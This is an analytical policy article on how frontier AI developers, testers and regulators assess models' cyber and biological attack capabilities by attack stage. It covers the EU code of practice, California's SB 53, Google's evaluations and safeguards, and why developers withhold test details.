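The UK's AI Security Institute reports cyber results mainly by the level of human skill a task requires. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. A minister or company director can easily understand this figure, but it doesn't show which part of an attack has become easier, because an apprentice-level task could come from any part.

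AISI provides some of the missing information by publishing how many steps a model completes on average in its ranges, and sometimes where the model stalls. The steps come from AISI's own scenarios rather than a standard list of stages, so nobody can directly compare the results with those from another developer's test. Readers can also overinterpret the results. Airbus Protect described the first test of Mythos Preview as covering "real-world cyber capabilities", although the range had no active defenders.

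The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported cyber results by benchmark rather than by stage of attack. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* calls the US process for testing models' cyber abilities "largely ad hoc" and reports that leading AI companies are pushing back against it. A common set of attack stages could make such tests more predictable, though companies might still object to being tested.

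### What the law requires

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific requirements. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories must write scenarios for serious risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, then model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. Their methods must be at least state of the art.

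The code doesn't name the kill chain, ATT&CK or any list of biological stages. METR (2025), in a model safety framework based partly on the code, quotes the code's definition of "state of the art" as work that "goes beyond best practice". A company could therefore find it hard to justify a threat model without any attack stages, particularly after its own industry body had recommended them. But it could choose different stages from its competitors.

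California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they take account of standards and industry-consensus best practices, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law names an attack taxonomy or requires developers to break attacks into stages.

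The California law may still give the Forum's report some influence. The web version says that developers "often" set out kill chains, which a regulator could treat as evidence of an industry practice. The PDF says that they "should", which is better evidence of what the industry thinks its members ought to do. In either case, a company could nominally follow the recommendation by including a kill-chain diagram in its framework without changing its tests.

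### Where the stages made a difference

The best evidence that a taxonomy has affected a decision is that the company would otherwise have acted differently. Google's cyber evaluations meet this standard, because Google commissioned new challenges to cover all seven of its attack types, included tests of staying hidden that many other evaluators lack, and retired tests that added little. OpenAI's early biology tests also meet it, because OpenAI wrote each one for a particular stage.

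Other evaluations use the taxonomy for little more than labelling results. Google's outside testers "loosely aligned" their tasks with ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain, which combines ideas from the two main cyber taxonomies. Google DeepMind reports the testers' conclusions about speed and difficulty but no results for individual stages. The labels may have helped the testers choose varied tasks, but readers can't use them to find a weakness.

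The effect on safeguards is harder to see. Google says that it used its cost estimates for each stage to judge how well its safeguards would work. This is sensible, because blocking help with a stage that already costs attackers little would do little to raise their costs. The Forum similarly suggests that developers concentrate on refusing or monitoring requests that concern bottlenecks.

However, many of the strongest safeguards don't depend on dividing an attack into stages. When Google or Anthropic gives a powerful model only to vetted defenders, it limits access to all of the model's skills. The companies might have made the same decision after seeing one alarming result for a whole attack. Restricting the whole model is safer when a company doesn't know which stages matter most, but it denies useful help to many legitimate users. Better knowledge of the stages could let a developer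 release more of a model's abilities while restricting those that would help attackers most.

Other considerations can outweigh the test results. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider whether rival models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add less risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company did it, each could end up waiting for another to act first. Developers can't determine from a stage score how much weight to give a competitor's behaviour.

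### Why companies withhold the details

Developers give several reasons for publishing so little about stages. In biology, they fear teaching people about weapons. In cybersecurity, if they published their challenges, they might soon be unable to tell whether a new model had solved them or reproduced answers from its training data.

Commercial secrecy can also limit what developers disclose. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards don't address. It may share the design and results of its tests, subject to concerns about security and "proprietary and sensitive information". California's law lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain why.

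These are good reasons to keep the tasks private, but weaker reasons to withhold the scores. Reporting that a model solved two of five challenges on evading detection wouldn't reveal how to evade it. The score might help an attacker choose between models, but anyone with access to the models could learn much the same by trying them. A company might fear that readers would put too much trust in small samples, but it could publish the number of challenges and attempts alongside the score. In November 2025 Google said it hoped to release more details of its new challenges later.

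Secrecy matters more because companies judge their own results. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, credits the company with several improvements but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". If Google's experts overestimate the importance of one stage or overlook another, few people outside the company could notice.

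Regulators could see more than the public does. Signatories to the EU code send detailed reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, while companies following an earlier version of METR's model framework (METR, 2025) would publish summaries only "as necessary". Officials could use the detailed reports to ask each company for the number of tests and successes at every stage, the edition of any taxonomy it used, and the stages it left out. They could then compare companies without making the tasks public, if they also asked how each company defined its stages.
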